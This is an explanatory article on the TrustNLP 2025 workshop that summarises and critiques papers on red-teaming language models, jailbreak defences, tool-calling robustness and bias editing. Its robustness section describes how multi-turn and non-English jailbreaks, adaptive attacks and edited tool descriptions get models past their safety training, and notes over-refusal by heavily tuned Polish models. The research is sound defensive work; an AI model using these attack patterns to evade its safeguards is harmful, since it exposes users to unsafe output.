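# TrustNLP 2025: the Fifth Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing

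## What was TrustNLP 2025, and how did it continue the earlier workshops?

TrustNLP 2025, the Fifth Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing, was a research meeting held in Albuquerque, New Mexico, on 3 May 2025. Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Most NLP research today is about language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text to predict which words are likely to come next. A model that does this well enough can answer questions, summarise documents and hold a conversation. It can also state falsehoods, repeat prejudices from its training text, reveal private data, or help with something dangerous if a user words the request cleverly. Researchers have presented work on these problems at TrustNLP every year since 2021.

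A workshop in this field is a small, specialised meeting that runs alongside a large conference and has its own organisers, call for papers and reviewers. The host in 2025 was NAACL, the conference of the Nations of the Americas Chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The ACL is the field's main scholarly society. The "NA" used to stand for "North American", and the 2025 conference was the first under the new name (NAACL, 2025).

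The ACL publishes papers from its conferences and their workshops in the ACL Anthology, a free online archive. Each meeting's papers form a volume called its proceedings. An archival paper appears in the proceedings and counts as published. A non-archival paper is presented at the workshop but not included in the proceedings, so its authors can still publish it elsewhere, and it may already have been published. TrustNLP offered both options on its site, *Fifth Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing* (2025). It also invited authors from the Findings of NAACL 2025, a companion series for papers that passed review but did not get a place in the main programme.

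### The day and its papers

The main conference ran from 30 April to 2 May, and NAACL (2025) reserved the next two days for workshops and tutorials. Its programme lists TrustNLP in the San Miguel room on Saturday 3 May, from 9:00 to 17:30, at the same time as ten other workshops. The workshop's site gives the dates as "May 3-4", but those are probably just NAACL's two workshop days. A different workshop, on negative results, was in San Miguel on the Sunday, and Underline (2025), the company that hosted the recordings, dates the TrustNLP presentations to 3 May. People who could not travel could join by video.

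The organisers received 66 submissions and accepted 45 (68%), according to the front matter of the proceedings, *The 5th Workshop on Trustworthy NLP* (2025). They report 37 archival papers, but the table of contents lists 38. The Anthology's record of TrustNLP's *Proceedings of the 5th Workshop on Trustworthy NLP* (2025) also lists 38, by 165 authors. The figure of 37 is evidently one too low, which means seven accepted papers are not in the volume.

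Review was double-blind, meaning that authors and reviewers did not know each other's names. Papers already reviewed at ACL, EMNLP or EACL (three of the field's large conferences) or through ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing pool that ACL conferences share, could use a fast track if their average score was above 2.5. Authors using it had to attach the earlier reviews and a short statement of what they had since revised. Ordinary submissions closed on 7 February, a week later than first planned, and decisions followed on 1 March. TrustNLP also asked every author for a section on limitations and a statement on broader impact.

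The workshop's community is small. Five of the 45 reviewers' names also appear among the volume's authors. One of the five, Vipula Rawte, co-wrote four of the 38 papers, and Kai-Wei Chang, an organiser, co-wrote another. Such overlap is common at workshops, and the usual safeguard is to hide authors' names from reviewers. The workshop accepted two in three submissions, so acceptance alone is fairly weak evidence of a paper's quality.

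### Organisers, sponsors and speakers

Twelve people organised the workshop and edited its proceedings. Six of them worked at Amazon: Jwala Dhamala, Anoop Kumar, Ninareh Mehrabi, Anil Ramakrishna, Kai-Wei Chang and Aram Galstyan. Chang was also at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and Galstyan at the Information Sciences Institute of the University of Southern California. Yixin Wan was at UCLA, and Yang Trista Cao and Anubrata Das were at the University of Texas at Austin. TrustNLP listed no affiliation for Rahul Gupta, Tharindu Kumarage and Satyapriya Krishna.

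Of the nine organisers with a printed affiliation, seven belonged to Amazon, UCLA or both. Amazon was also one of the two sponsors, alongside the American bank Capital One. Amazon sells language models, so it had a commercial interest in the subject of a workshop that it helped to fund and whose organisers included at least half from its own staff. Double-blind review limits how much this tie could affect any single paper, but it doesn't cover the speakers, panellists and topics, which the organisers chose. In August 2026, thirteen present and past organisers published a review of the series, *From Interpretability to Control* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). By then Gupta, Kumarage and Cao all still listed Amazon as their employer, while Mehrabi and Ramakrishna had moved to Meta.

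The organisers announced three keynote speakers. Mor Geva, of Tel Aviv University and Google, studies what happens inside a language model between input and output. She and Daniela Gottesman developed KEEN, a method that uses a model's internal numbers to predict how factual its output will be before it has written anything. Eric Wallace, of OpenAI, works on security. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that attackers can hijack models because models often give text from untrusted sources the same priority as the developer's instructions, and they trained models to rank the two. Wallace's earlier research included work on how models memorise their training data, according to a profile by the computing association USENIX.

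Niloofar Mireshghallah, then at the University of Washington, studies privacy. She holds that privacy is violated more by information moving from one social setting to another against people's expectations than by exposure itself. Researchers call this idea contextual integrity, and in 2023 she and her colleagues released ConfAIde, which tests whether language models respect it.

The rest of the day consisted of an industry panel, a session of short talks by authors, and a poster session, where authors display printed summaries of their work and answer questions. The organisers did not publish the keynote titles, the panellists' names or any awards. Mireshghallah's own list of talks includes the date of her keynote but not its title.

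### Six editions

In the preface to the *Proceedings of the First Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing* (2021), the founders explained why they started the series. Researchers had long worked mainly to make models more accurate. More recently they had begun to ask that models also be fair and protect privacy, but they seldom studied these demands together, and the founders saw important questions where they overlap. Their examples of everyday technology were virtual assistants, recommendation systems and tools for managing one's health. For the fourth workshop, held with NAACL on 21 June 2024, Chang, Ovalle and colleagues (2024) instead wrote about ChatGPT, Claude and programs that make video from text in the *Proceedings of the 4th Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing*.

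| Year | Place | Archival papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Online | 8 |
| 2022 | Seattle | 8 |
| 2023 | Toronto | 28 |
| 2024 | Mexico City | 21 |
| 2025 | Albuquerque | 38 |
| 2026 | San Diego | 41 |

These add up to 144. (The Anthology's page for the workshop lists one more item for each of the first five volumes because it counts the front matter.) The yearly count jumped in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, dipped in 2024, and jumped again in 2025.

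Nine of the twelve editors of the 2025 volume had edited earlier ones. Chang and Dhamala had edited every volume since the first, Galstyan and Cao every volume since 2022, and Mehrabi, Kumar and Gupta every volume since 2023. These seven were among the nine editors of the 2024 volume. Ramakrishna and Krishna, who had helped edit the first volume, returned in 2025, and Das, Kumarage and Wan were new.

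Several subjects also carried over from earlier workshops. In 2021 Abigail Matthews and colleagues measured gender bias in Wikipedia text in nine languages, and in 2025 YiTian Ding and colleagues looked for gender bias in ChatGPT's output in several languages. In 2023 Gwenyth Portillo Wightman, Alexandra Delucia and Mark Dredze estimated a model's confidence from how much its answers agreed when the prompt was reworded. Two years later Zhengyan Shi and colleagues used disagreement between answers to recognise ambiguous questions. The 2024 volume included work by Yash Kumar Lal and colleagues on red-teaming, which means testing a model by trying to make it produce unsafe output, and the 2025 volume had several papers on the subject.

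### What the papers were about

To measure how the subjects shifted, Gupta and colleagues sorted all 144 archival papers into six categories. They took most of these from two existing schemes for testing language models, TrustLLM and DecodingTrust, and added explainability because so many of the early papers were about it. The categories are:

- fairness and bias, which includes toxic language
- robustness, meaning how little a model's behaviour changes when someone alters its input, by accident or on purpose; this category also takes in attacks and defences
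- privacy
- machine ethics and safety
- truthfulness, which covers false output and whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right
- explainability, or methods for finding out why a model does what it does

A paper could have more than one label, or none, but only for what it was mainly about.

One of the authors labelled every paper from its title and abstract. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Amazon's Nova Lite 2.0, did the same from the same definitions. All three agreed completely on 87 papers, or 60%. For the other 57 the human looked at the models' labels, changed some of the original ones, and settled the final version. The result for each year:

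| Category | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 14 | 13 | 38 |
| Fairness and bias | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 30 |
| Explainability | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 13 | 29 |
| Robustness | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 27 |
| Ethics and safety | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 20 |
| Privacy | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

How far can one rely on these numbers? The review has the human and each model agreeing on more than 90% of individual decisions, which sounds better than it is. With 144 papers and six categories there are 864 yes-or-no decisions, and only 153 of them ended as a yes. Someone who answered no every time would match the final labels on 82% of decisions. For this reason the authors also report Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that chance alone would produce:

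κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of decisions on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share expected if each had assigned the same number of labels at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Before the human revised anything, kappa between the human and Claude was 0.89 for fairness, 0.88 for privacy, 0.75 for robustness, 0.74 for explainability, 0.65 for truthfulness and 0.53 for ethics and safety. Nova's figures were mostly somewhat lower, and its lowest was also for ethics and safety, at 0.51.

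That weakness affects the 2025 counts. In the final labels, none of the eight robustness papers counts as safety, although most of them are about red-teaming or jailbreaks, which are inputs written to get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. Claude gave five of the eight both labels and counted six safety papers in total, twice the number in the table. It also counted four explainability papers instead of two, because it included two studies that look for bias inside the model. The table's counts for safety and explainability therefore depend a good deal on one annotator's judgment of what belongs in each category. The count of 14 for truthfulness is more reliable, because Claude gave that label to the same 14 papers. The final labels leave four of the 38 papers uncategorized, including one that compares small models with large ones.

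Readers have other reasons for some caution. The authors run the series they are reviewing, and only one human did the labelling, so nobody knows how far a second person would have agreed. Titles and abstracts show what authors chose to highlight, and a long paper may do more. The running text also doesn't match the table. For 2026 it gives 11 papers on explainability and 8 on safety, while the table gives 13 and 9. It also describes privacy as new in 2023, though the table has a privacy paper from 2021.

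In the abstract, truthfulness makes up 37% of papers "by 2025-2026", but that figure is correct only for 2025 (14 of 38). The share is 34% for the two years together (27 of 79) and 32% for 2026 alone. Truthfulness grew from nothing into the largest subject, but on these counts its share peaked in 2025.

As the workshop grew, fairness's share of the papers fell from 31% (5 of the first 16) to 18% (7 of 38) in 2025. Gupta and colleagues describe fairness as the most stable subject, which is true of the number of papers, at six or seven every year since 2023. Robustness has been steadier as a share, at between 20% and 24% in every edition since 2023.

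Privacy was second on the list of topics in the 2025 call for papers and had a keynote speaker, yet only one archival paper was mainly about it. One likely reason is that NAACL held a separate workshop on privacy in NLP the next day. The number of papers on a topic at one workshop partly reflects where authors chose to submit. To address doubts of this kind, the review compares the workshop's papers with 2,169 papers from the ACL, NAACL, EACL and EMNLP conferences, which Claude sorted in the same way. The mix of subjects looks similar, but the review gives no statistic for how similar. The conference papers were also picked by searching titles for about 30 words such as "bias" and "jailbreak", so the comparison leaves out papers on trust whose titles had none of those words.

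The review's boldest claim is that the workshop's subjects follow new abilities in AI, with a "stable multi-month research lag". The 2023 edition, the first after ChatGPT came out, gives this some support. It had six papers each on robustness and truthfulness, while the first two years had none on either. Growth alone does not explain this well. If one paper in five had been about robustness all along, the chance of finding none among the first 16 would be about 3%. The truthfulness papers also fit the claim, since one of them is about whether the evaluation of ChatGPT can be trusted. The robustness papers fit it badly, because the problems they study did not depend on chatbots. *IMBERT* protects BERT, a model from 2018, against hidden triggers, and Xi Cao and colleagues changed syllables in Tibetan script to fool a classifier.

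The evidence for the later cases is weaker. For 2024, the claim is that better models led researchers to study conflicts between goals, and the evidence is mainly two papers, one by Minh Duc Bui and Katharina von der Wense on fairness and efficiency, and one by Stephanie Brandl, Emanuele Bugliarello and Ilias Chalkidis on fairness and explanations. The next claim connects the arrival of AI agents and of models that handle images and sound in 2024 and 2025 with a turn to safety and explainability in 2025 and 2026. But the authors' own table shows no such turn in 2025: there were three papers on safety, the same as the year before, and two on explainability, one fewer. The rise came only in 2026. A workshop that meets once a year, and that in 2025 required submissions three months ahead, is also too infrequent to measure a lag of some months.

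## Do language models withstand attacks and changed inputs?

Companies train their models to refuse some requests, such as a request for help with a burglary. Researchers test that training by red-teaming the model, often with jailbreaks. They usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce an unsafe response. A model can reach a perfect 0% by refusing everything, so the attack success rate means little without the false reject rate, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

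Because there were thousands of responses to read, researchers at TrustNLP 2025 mostly used other language models to judge which were unsafe and which were refusals. The choice of judge changes the results considerably.

### More turns and more languages

Ruoxi Cheng and colleagues (2025) got past the safeguards of models that take images as well as text. Much red-teaming consists of single messages in English. In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues (2025) tested whole conversations in seven languages: English, Spanish, French, German, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese.

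The team, all at Amazon, started from 1,485 opening messages on seven subjects, including self-injury, misinformation and privacy. Language models had written 1,190 of these. After each reply a model called Mixtral wrote the next message in English, and translation software put it into the language under test. Every conversation ran for five turns, a turn being one message and one reply. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then read the replies in English and marked each as safe or unsafe. The six models under test all date from 2024. These are their attack success rates after five turns, in percent:

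| Model | English | German | Hindi | Japanese | All seven languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 59 | 80 | 88 | 94 | 75 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41 | 64 | 81 | 85 | 65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27 | 35 | 52 | 65 | 41 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41 | 42 | 55 | 63 | 46 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 40 | 45 | 57 | 58 | 48 |
| Command R+ | 38 | 52 | 63 | 61 | 53 |

Every model did worse in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese than in English. (The average for these three languages is 65%. The 68% that Singhania and colleagues report leaves out Arabic.) Meta does not officially support Japanese or Arabic in its Llama models, but the models will converse in both, so people can use them in languages in which Meta may never have tested their safety.

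The abstract reports its two results in relative terms. The first is that models were on average 71% more vulnerable after five turns of English than after one. In absolute terms, the share of unsafe replies rose from 21% to 36%. These averages cover only the four larger models, because the team left out the two smallest Llamas for their poor safety.

The abstract also reports "up to 195% more" vulnerabilities in other languages than in single-turn English. That figure compares one turn of English (21%) with five turns of Japanese (62%), so both the language and the length of the conversation change. When both conversations last five turns, the rate is 72% higher in Japanese than in English.

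Part of the rise over five turns comes from how successful attacks are counted. A conversation counts as a successful attack once any reply is unsafe, so the rate can never fall, and a longer conversation gives the attacker more chances. If every turn carried the same independent risk of 21%, about 69% of conversations would have included an unsafe reply by the fifth turn. The actual figure was 36%, and each later turn added fewer new failures. One-message tests clearly miss many failures. It is less clear that a model's safety wears down as a conversation goes on, which is how Singhania and colleagues interpret the result. An initial refusal even seemed to protect against later failures. When the first reply was a refusal, only about 7% of conversations later became unsafe, compared with 55% of all conversations.

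The team also tried a different judge, Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3, and got attack success rates four to five times lower. They read some of the responses and concluded that Llama Guard was missing many unsafe ones. They gave no figures for how often either judge was wrong. Both judges rated responses in non-Latin-alphabet languages as less safe, so that pattern is more reliable than any particular percentage.

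### Safety and refusals in Polish

*Rainbow-Teaming for the Polish Language* (Krasnodębska, Chrabąszcz and Kusa, 2025) measured both rates. It is presented as a reproducibility study of Rainbow Teaming, a method that Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues introduced in 2024 for automatically generating varied attack prompts. The new study is closer to an adaptation, since it did not try to match the original results. It kept the idea of combining kinds of harm with styles of asking, and used 14 kinds and 10 styles. Bielik-11B, a Polish model, wrote the harmful prompts as well as harmless questions on the same topics, such as one about the legal consequences of infringing a trademark. Filtering left 18,656 harmful prompts and 9,724 harmless ones.

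| Model | Attack success rate | False reject rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik 7B | 63.8% | 0.5% |
| Bielik 11B | 45.3% | 0.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 31.9% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.3% | 0.4% |
| Mistral Nemo | 21.9% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7% | 0.9% |
| PLLuM Mixtral 8x7B | 1.0% | 9.2% |
| PLLuM Mistral 12B | 0.8% | 8.9% |
| PLLuM Llama 8B | 0.8% | 5.3% |
| PLLuM Llama 70B | 0.6% | 6.5% |

The PLLuM models are versions of Llama, Mistral and Mixtral with further training on Polish text and on Polish attacks. Almost no attacks on them succeeded, but they refused far more harmless questions than the ordinary versions did. If 100 of 10,000 requests were attacks, then at the rates in the table the ordinary Mixtral would give 32 unsafe responses and wrongly refuse about 58 harmless requests. The PLLuM version would give one unsafe response and wrongly refuse about 911. The harmless questions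 in this test all touched on sensitive subjects such as crime, so the gap in wrong refusals would probably be smaller in everyday use. Krasnodębska and colleagues suggest prioritising fewer unsafe answers in medicine and fewer refusals in general use.

Relying on Llama Guard to decide which responses were unsafe is a weakness here too. The authors warn that it may be less accurate in Polish, and Singhania and colleagues' comparison suggests that it may also have missed many unsafe responses. In a follow-up two months later, *PL-Guard*, Krasnodebska, Seweryn and colleagues (2025) trained several safety classifiers on Polish data. One based on the Polish language model HerBERT did better than Llama Guard, especially on text altered to mislead classifiers.

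The authors judged the refusals with a PLLuM model they describe as their own, so they were partly testing their own work with their own tool. The PLLuM models had also been trained on Polish attacks, which may have resembled those in the test. Still, attacks succeeded so much less often on the PLLuM models than on the others that these problems don't easily explain the difference. The suggestion that general models may be more permissive in Polish than in English has less support, because the authors ran no English test. They also tested only single messages.

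### Letting a model correct its own answer

Training a model for safety takes a lot of computing power, and new jailbreaks can appear before the training catches up. Kim and Cho (2025), in *Break the Breakout*, looked for a defence that works on a model as it is. Their method, self-refine, has these steps:

1. The model answers the prompt as usual.
2. A separate model, called the cost model, scores the answer for harm. If the score is zero or lower, the user gets the answer.
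3. If the score is higher, the model gets its own answer back with an instruction to describe what is harmful about it.
4. The model uses this criticism to write a new answer. It should refuse, explain the risk and offer a harmless alternative.
5. The cost model scores the new answer. The process repeats until an answer passes or the rounds run out.

The rewriting sometimes failed because the model reread the jailbreak and followed it again. To prevent this, Kim and Cho put the prompt and the bad answer inside code or JSON, a format that programs use to store data under labels. The model was then more likely to treat them as material to examine than as instructions.

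They tested three models from 2023 with 619 jailbreak prompts and collected 2,623 responses from each. Llama-2 had safety training, while Starling and Zephyr had little or none. The table gives attack success rates after one round. SmoothLLM, an earlier method that also needs no retraining, was the best of the three competing defences on Starling and Zephyr.

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Self-refine | Self-refine with JSON |
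|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 11.9% | 10.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Starling 7B | 74.1% | 47.9% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | 79.7% | 48.7% | 5.3% | 1.8% |

With ten rounds and JSON, the rate fell to 0.2% for Starling and 0.1% for Zephyr.

Kim and Cho conclude that models without safety training did better on safety tasks than a model with it. This is true if Starling after self-refine (2.0%) is compared with Llama-2 before it (11.9%). When both models used self-refine, Llama-2 was safer, at 0.0%. The claim has better support for helpfulness. GPT-4 compared the two models' safe answers to the same jailbreak prompts and judged Starling's at least as good in nearly 78% of cases. An automatic helpfulness score also favoured Starling. However, three human raters hardly agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.17, where 0 is chance) or with GPT-4 (0.04 to 0.13). Kim and Cho set the human ratings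 aside as unreliable, so they have not shown that people would find Starling's answers more helpful.

The attack success rates are also less reliable because the same cost model determines when to refine, when to stop and whether the attack succeeded. If it misclassifies a harmful answer as safe, the user gets that answer and it counts as a successful defence. The cost model was wrong about 4% of the time on a standard test, so the difference between 2.0% and 0.5% may not mean much. However, an error rate of that size could not produce the fall from 74%.

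Kim and Cho tested only jailbreak prompts, so they did not measure the false reject rate, which is how often a model refuses harmless prompts. *LLM Improvement for Jailbreak Defense*, an earlier paper on similar self-improvement methods, criticised evaluations that look mainly at attack success for missing such refusals. Self-refine should not affect most harmless requests, since it starts only when the cost model flags a problem, but this still needs to be measured.

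The paper lists other limits. All three models had about 7 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers), and larger or smaller models might behave differently. Repeated rounds take a lot of computation, and a few attacks still succeeded. The results also depend on settings such as the maximum length of an answer. Most tests limited answers to 128 tokens, or roughly 100 English words, so they could not detect harmful content that would have appeared later.

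### Judging a summary of the request

Rahman and Harris (2025), in *Summary the Savior*, try to stop harmful requests before the model sees them, whereas self-refine acts after the model has answered. A jailbreak can bury a harmful request in a lot of innocent text, and a good summary should expose it. One small language model picks out the words in the prompt that suggest harm. Another uses these words to write a short summary, with an instruction to classify the request and give reasons. A simple classifier then uses the summary to label the request harmful, harmless or ambiguous. The system blocks harmful requests and passes harmless ones to the model. It also passes on ambiguous requests, such as a writer's request for a story about a drug dealer who is never caught, with a message telling the model to be careful.

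Rahman and Harris tried eleven kinds of classifier, which were right between 66% and 81% of the time on the original prompts and 94% or 95% of the time on the summaries. The improvement is less impressive than it looks because the summary already contains a verdict, which leaves the classifier little to do. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, also supplied both the labels and the example summaries that the summariser learned from, so the 95% partly measures how well a small model reproduces a large one's judgments.

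The attack success rate, the share of attacks that get through, is a better test. Four sets of 100 stored attacks from JailbreakBench, a public collection, were run on Vicuna-13B, Llama-2 7B and GPT-4. With the defence, the rate was 0% in eleven of the twelve combinations of attack set and model, although three of these were already at 0% without any defence. The exception was one set on Vicuna, where the defence reduced the rate from 69% to 22%, while a rival method, Erase-and-Check, reduced it to 0%. Those attacks had been placed in the ambiguous group, and Vicuna, unlike Llama-2 and GPT-4, often failed to follow the message to be careful.

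Rahman and Harris checked for false refusals. On 200 mostly harmless prompts, Vicuna refused 3% and Llama-2 refused 7%, with or without the defence. When they blocked every ambiguous prompt, the rates rose to 9% and 12%. The sample is small (3% of 200 is six prompts), but the result supports having a middle group for ambiguous prompts.

The comparison with no defence is flawed because it used two different judges. Llama 3 70B decided whether attacks on the undefended models had succeeded, and Llama Guard decided for the defended ones, so some of the improvement could come from a more lenient judge. This does not affect two of the four attack sets, where the defence blocked every prompt and left nothing to judge. The authors are mainly concerned that no people helped to make or label the training data, so the system may have learned mistakes from GPT-4 and Llama.

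### Attackers who adapt

Both defences did well against existing attacks. A real attacker can learn how a defence works and revise an attack when it fails, which security researchers call an adaptive attack. A defence may stop every prompt in a stored collection because it has learned what those prompts look like, or because they were designed to beat something else. Success for either reason offers little protection against a person who keeps trying. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) makes this case against current defences in general. Its stronger adaptive attacks got past defences against jailbreaks and against prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads.

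The objection applies to both TrustNLP papers. Some of Kim and Cho's prompts came from automated searches, but those searches targeted the models without self-refine. An attacker who knew about the method would aim for harmful answers that the cost model passes, and the experiment would have recorded such answers as safe. The attacks Rahman and Harris used also predate their defence. Their training data came partly from JailbreakBench, so their system may have been trained on some of the same underlying requests that appear in the test.

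They conclude that their method "is not dependent on any attack", but tests on four stored sets can't establish that. Neither paper tested longer conversations, where Singhania and colleagues found many failures that a single message does not reveal. A filter that stops well-known jailbreaks still protects against people who copy them from the internet, but a result of 0% means only that these particular attacks failed.

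### Reworded requests and extra tools

Inputs also change without an attack, because two people can ask for the same thing in different words. A reliable model should do the same thing for both. This matters more when a model takes actions instead of only writing text. In function calling, a model receives a request and a list of software tools, picks the right tool and fills in the details that tool needs. For a question about next week's humidity in Miami, for example, it has to choose the humidity forecast tool and enter the place and the number of days.

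In *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025) made two altered versions of 200 cases from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test. For the first, they had a language model reword each request without changing its meaning. For the second, they kept the original requests but added tools similar to the correct one, raising the average number of tools per case from 2.7 to 5.6. They tested nine models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B.

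Rewording lowered the scores by 8% to 19%, again in relative terms. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, fell 15%, from 193 correct answers to 165. The scoring probably caused most of the drop, because the test accepts a detail only if it exactly matches one of a few listed answers. For the humidity question, these included "Miami" and "Miami, Florida". When the reworded request had "Miami,FL", models entered "Miami, FL" and the test marked them wrong.

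Between 70% and 90% of the errors after rewording involved a detail that did not match. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor attribute most of the failures to the scoring, but did not count how many of the rejected answers were acceptable. If all the answers with mismatched details were acceptable, Llama's 35 errors would fall to between 4 and 11. It made 7 errors before the rewording, so its performance might not have dropped at all. They recommend scoring by meaning, but left that for later work.

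The extra tools caused smaller drops, from 1% to 8%. A 1% drop is only two test cases out of 200, which could be chance. IBM's Granite 3.1 8B had the largest drop, from 189 correct to 174. (The percentages for Claude 3.5 Haiku do not match its scores, but this does not affect either range.) The scoring explains less of the drop here because the wording of the request stayed the same. Some of the mistakes were plainly the model's own. For example, one model was asked for Manchester United's position in the Premier League and fetched the whole league table, although a more precise tool was available.

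Models choose a tool from its written description. Faghih, Wang and colleagues later found, in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*, that some edits to a description could make models use the tool far more often than its competitors. The IBM study used single requests. In 2026 Waqas, Golthi and colleagues wrote in *Assertion-Conditioned Compliance* that researchers still knew too little about how tool-using models hold up over a whole conversation, even though the Berkeley leaderboard had given people confidence in them.

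To handle long tool lists, *AgentWeave* (2026) proposes a separate step that removes unsuitable tools before the model chooses. Most tests still give the model a fixed list. The extra step should help when most of the tools are unrelated to the request. It may help less with the errors that Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor found, because they added closely related tools, which such a step would probably keep.

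## Can bias be found and removed inside a model?

Changing one word in a sentence can also bring out a model's prejudices. Researchers write two versions of the sentence, one that fits a stereotype and one that goes against it, and compare how probable the model finds them. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasEdit*, give this pair:

- Girls tend to be more soft than boys.
- Girls tend to be more determined than boys.

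The stereotype score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped version the higher probability. A score of 50% counts as neutral, but the score ignores how large the difference in probability is. A model that gives the stereotyped version a much higher probability in half the pairs and a much lower one in the other half would also score 50%, even though it isn't neutral on any pair.

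The pairs come from two public collections, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. StereoSet adds a third version with a meaningless word, such as "fish" in place of "soft". The language modelling score is the percentage of comparisons in which the model ranks a sensible version above the meaningless one.

### Editing the weights

Retraining a large model on balanced text is expensive, and a prompt that asks for fairness leaves the model itself as it was. Xu and colleagues instead change a few of its parameters, also called weights. Their method works like this:

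1. The model reads stereotyped and anti-stereotyped versions of some sentences. A formula called the debiasing loss measures how differently it treats them.
2. The gradient of this loss shows how the loss would respond to a small change in each of the selected weights.
3. A small neural network, the editor, takes the gradient as its input and outputs a change to those weights.
4. Adding the change gives the edited model.

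While the editor is learning, the language model's original weights stay fixed. The editor has to reduce two losses at once:

L_d = KL(P′(stereo) ‖ P′(anti)) + KL(P′(anti) ‖ P′(stereo))

L_r = KL(P(meaningless) ‖ P′(meaningless))

P and P′ are the model's probabilities before and after the edit. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they are the same. The debiasing loss L_d therefore pushes the edited model to treat both versions alike. It includes KL in both directions because the value depends on which set comes first. The retention loss L_r penalises any change in how the model treats the meaningless sentence, to protect its general command of language. The total loss is L_d + λL_r, where λ, between 1 and 5, sets the weight of L_r.

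The team tested four models on StereoSet sentences whose key words did not appear in the training set. The table gives percentages before and after editing:

| Model | Gender stereotypes | Race stereotypes | Religion stereotypes | Language modelling (gender sentences) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 65.6 → 49.4 | 61.6 → 56.3 | 62.6 → 53.6 | 93.4 → 84.6 |
| Gemma 2B | 69.3 → 48.6 | 64.2 → 55.9 | 62.4 → 47.4 | 94.6 → 89.8 |
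| Mistral 7B | 70.2 → 46.2 | 65.0 → 51.5 | 56.1 → 50.4 | 93.6 → 84.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.3 → 49.2 | 65.0 → 53.5 | 60.9 → 51.1 | 95.8 → 82.4 |

On CrowS-Pairs, the scores fell from 60–73% to 49–55%. BiasEdit came closer to 50% than four earlier methods in 11 of the 12 StereoSet comparisons. The exception was racial bias in Mistral, where one of them got slightly closer but lowered the language modelling score by 29 points.

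According to the abstract, editing has "little to no impact" on general capabilities. Three standard tests of reading, knowledge and common sense mostly support this. Llama 3 had the largest drop, from 70% to 65% on one test, and every other drop was under two points. The language modelling results support it less, since Llama 3 ranked nonsense above sense in about 4% of the gender comparisons before editing and about 18% afterwards. Editing did far more damage without the retention loss, lowering GPT-2 medium's language modelling score by 52 to 62 points.

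A further test raises doubts about the stereotype score itself. Xu and colleagues replaced the key words with synonyms, and the unedited Llama 3 dropped from 72% to 45% on gender. A score that moves so far when "soft" becomes another word for soft depends a good deal on the particular words. Editing brought 8 of the 12 synonym scores closer to 50%, but it moved Mistral's gender score from 48% to 58%. (The edited Llama 3's three scores match those in the main test to within 0.01 points, which may be a copying error.)

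Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only ready-made sentences, not text that the models generate. *BiasFreeBench* (2025) compares debiasing methods on chat models' responses. Xu and colleagues also left out StereoSet's sentences about professions, which matters because *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) warns that reducing one kind of bias can make others worse.

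### Gender information that stays inside

A model can give neutral output and still carry information about gender in its internal representations, the numbers it computes between input and output. In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) measured how much of this information encoders carry. Encoders turn text into numbers for search or classification and do not write text. Most of the models studied were versions of BERT and RoBERTa, from 2018 and 2019, and the newest was JINA Embeddings, from 2023.

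They used 396,347 short biographies and trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict each person's gender from the numbers at one layer of the model. Accuracy alone is a poor guide because a probe can learn to predict some labels correctly even from random numbers. They therefore measured how many bits it would take to send someone the full list of genders. With two possible labels and no probe, each label takes one bit. With the probe, the sender uses one bit per label for the first batch, trains the probe on that batch, and uses its predictions to shorten the next one. The probe then trains on both batches, and the process repeats to the end of the list. A label that the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so confident correct predictions take almost none.

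compression = bits without the probe / bits with the probe

(The paper prints this fraction upside down, but its results match the version here.) A compression of 1 means the representations don't help. Compression was 23.1 in the final layer of BERT-large, so 1,000 labels would take only about 43 bits to encode.

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar then applied four debiasing methods. The most revealing comparison is between two versions of BERT-large, both debiased with text in which the gendered words had been changed. One was trained on such text from the start, and the other only after its normal training. On DiFair, a test of output where 100 is best, they scored 84.3 and 84.6, up from 58.7 for the ordinary model. But compression inside the models was 12.0 in the first and 20.3 in the second, a difference that the DiFair scores did not show.

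The abstract also reports that debiasing sometimes increases bias inside a model while reducing it in the output. The example with figures is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. In BERT-base, dropout raised compression from 23.5 to 24.6 and lowered the CrowS-Pairs score from 58.0% to 57.3%. Both changes are small, so the example is weak. The paper has much better evidence that gender information survives debiasing than that debiasing adds to it.

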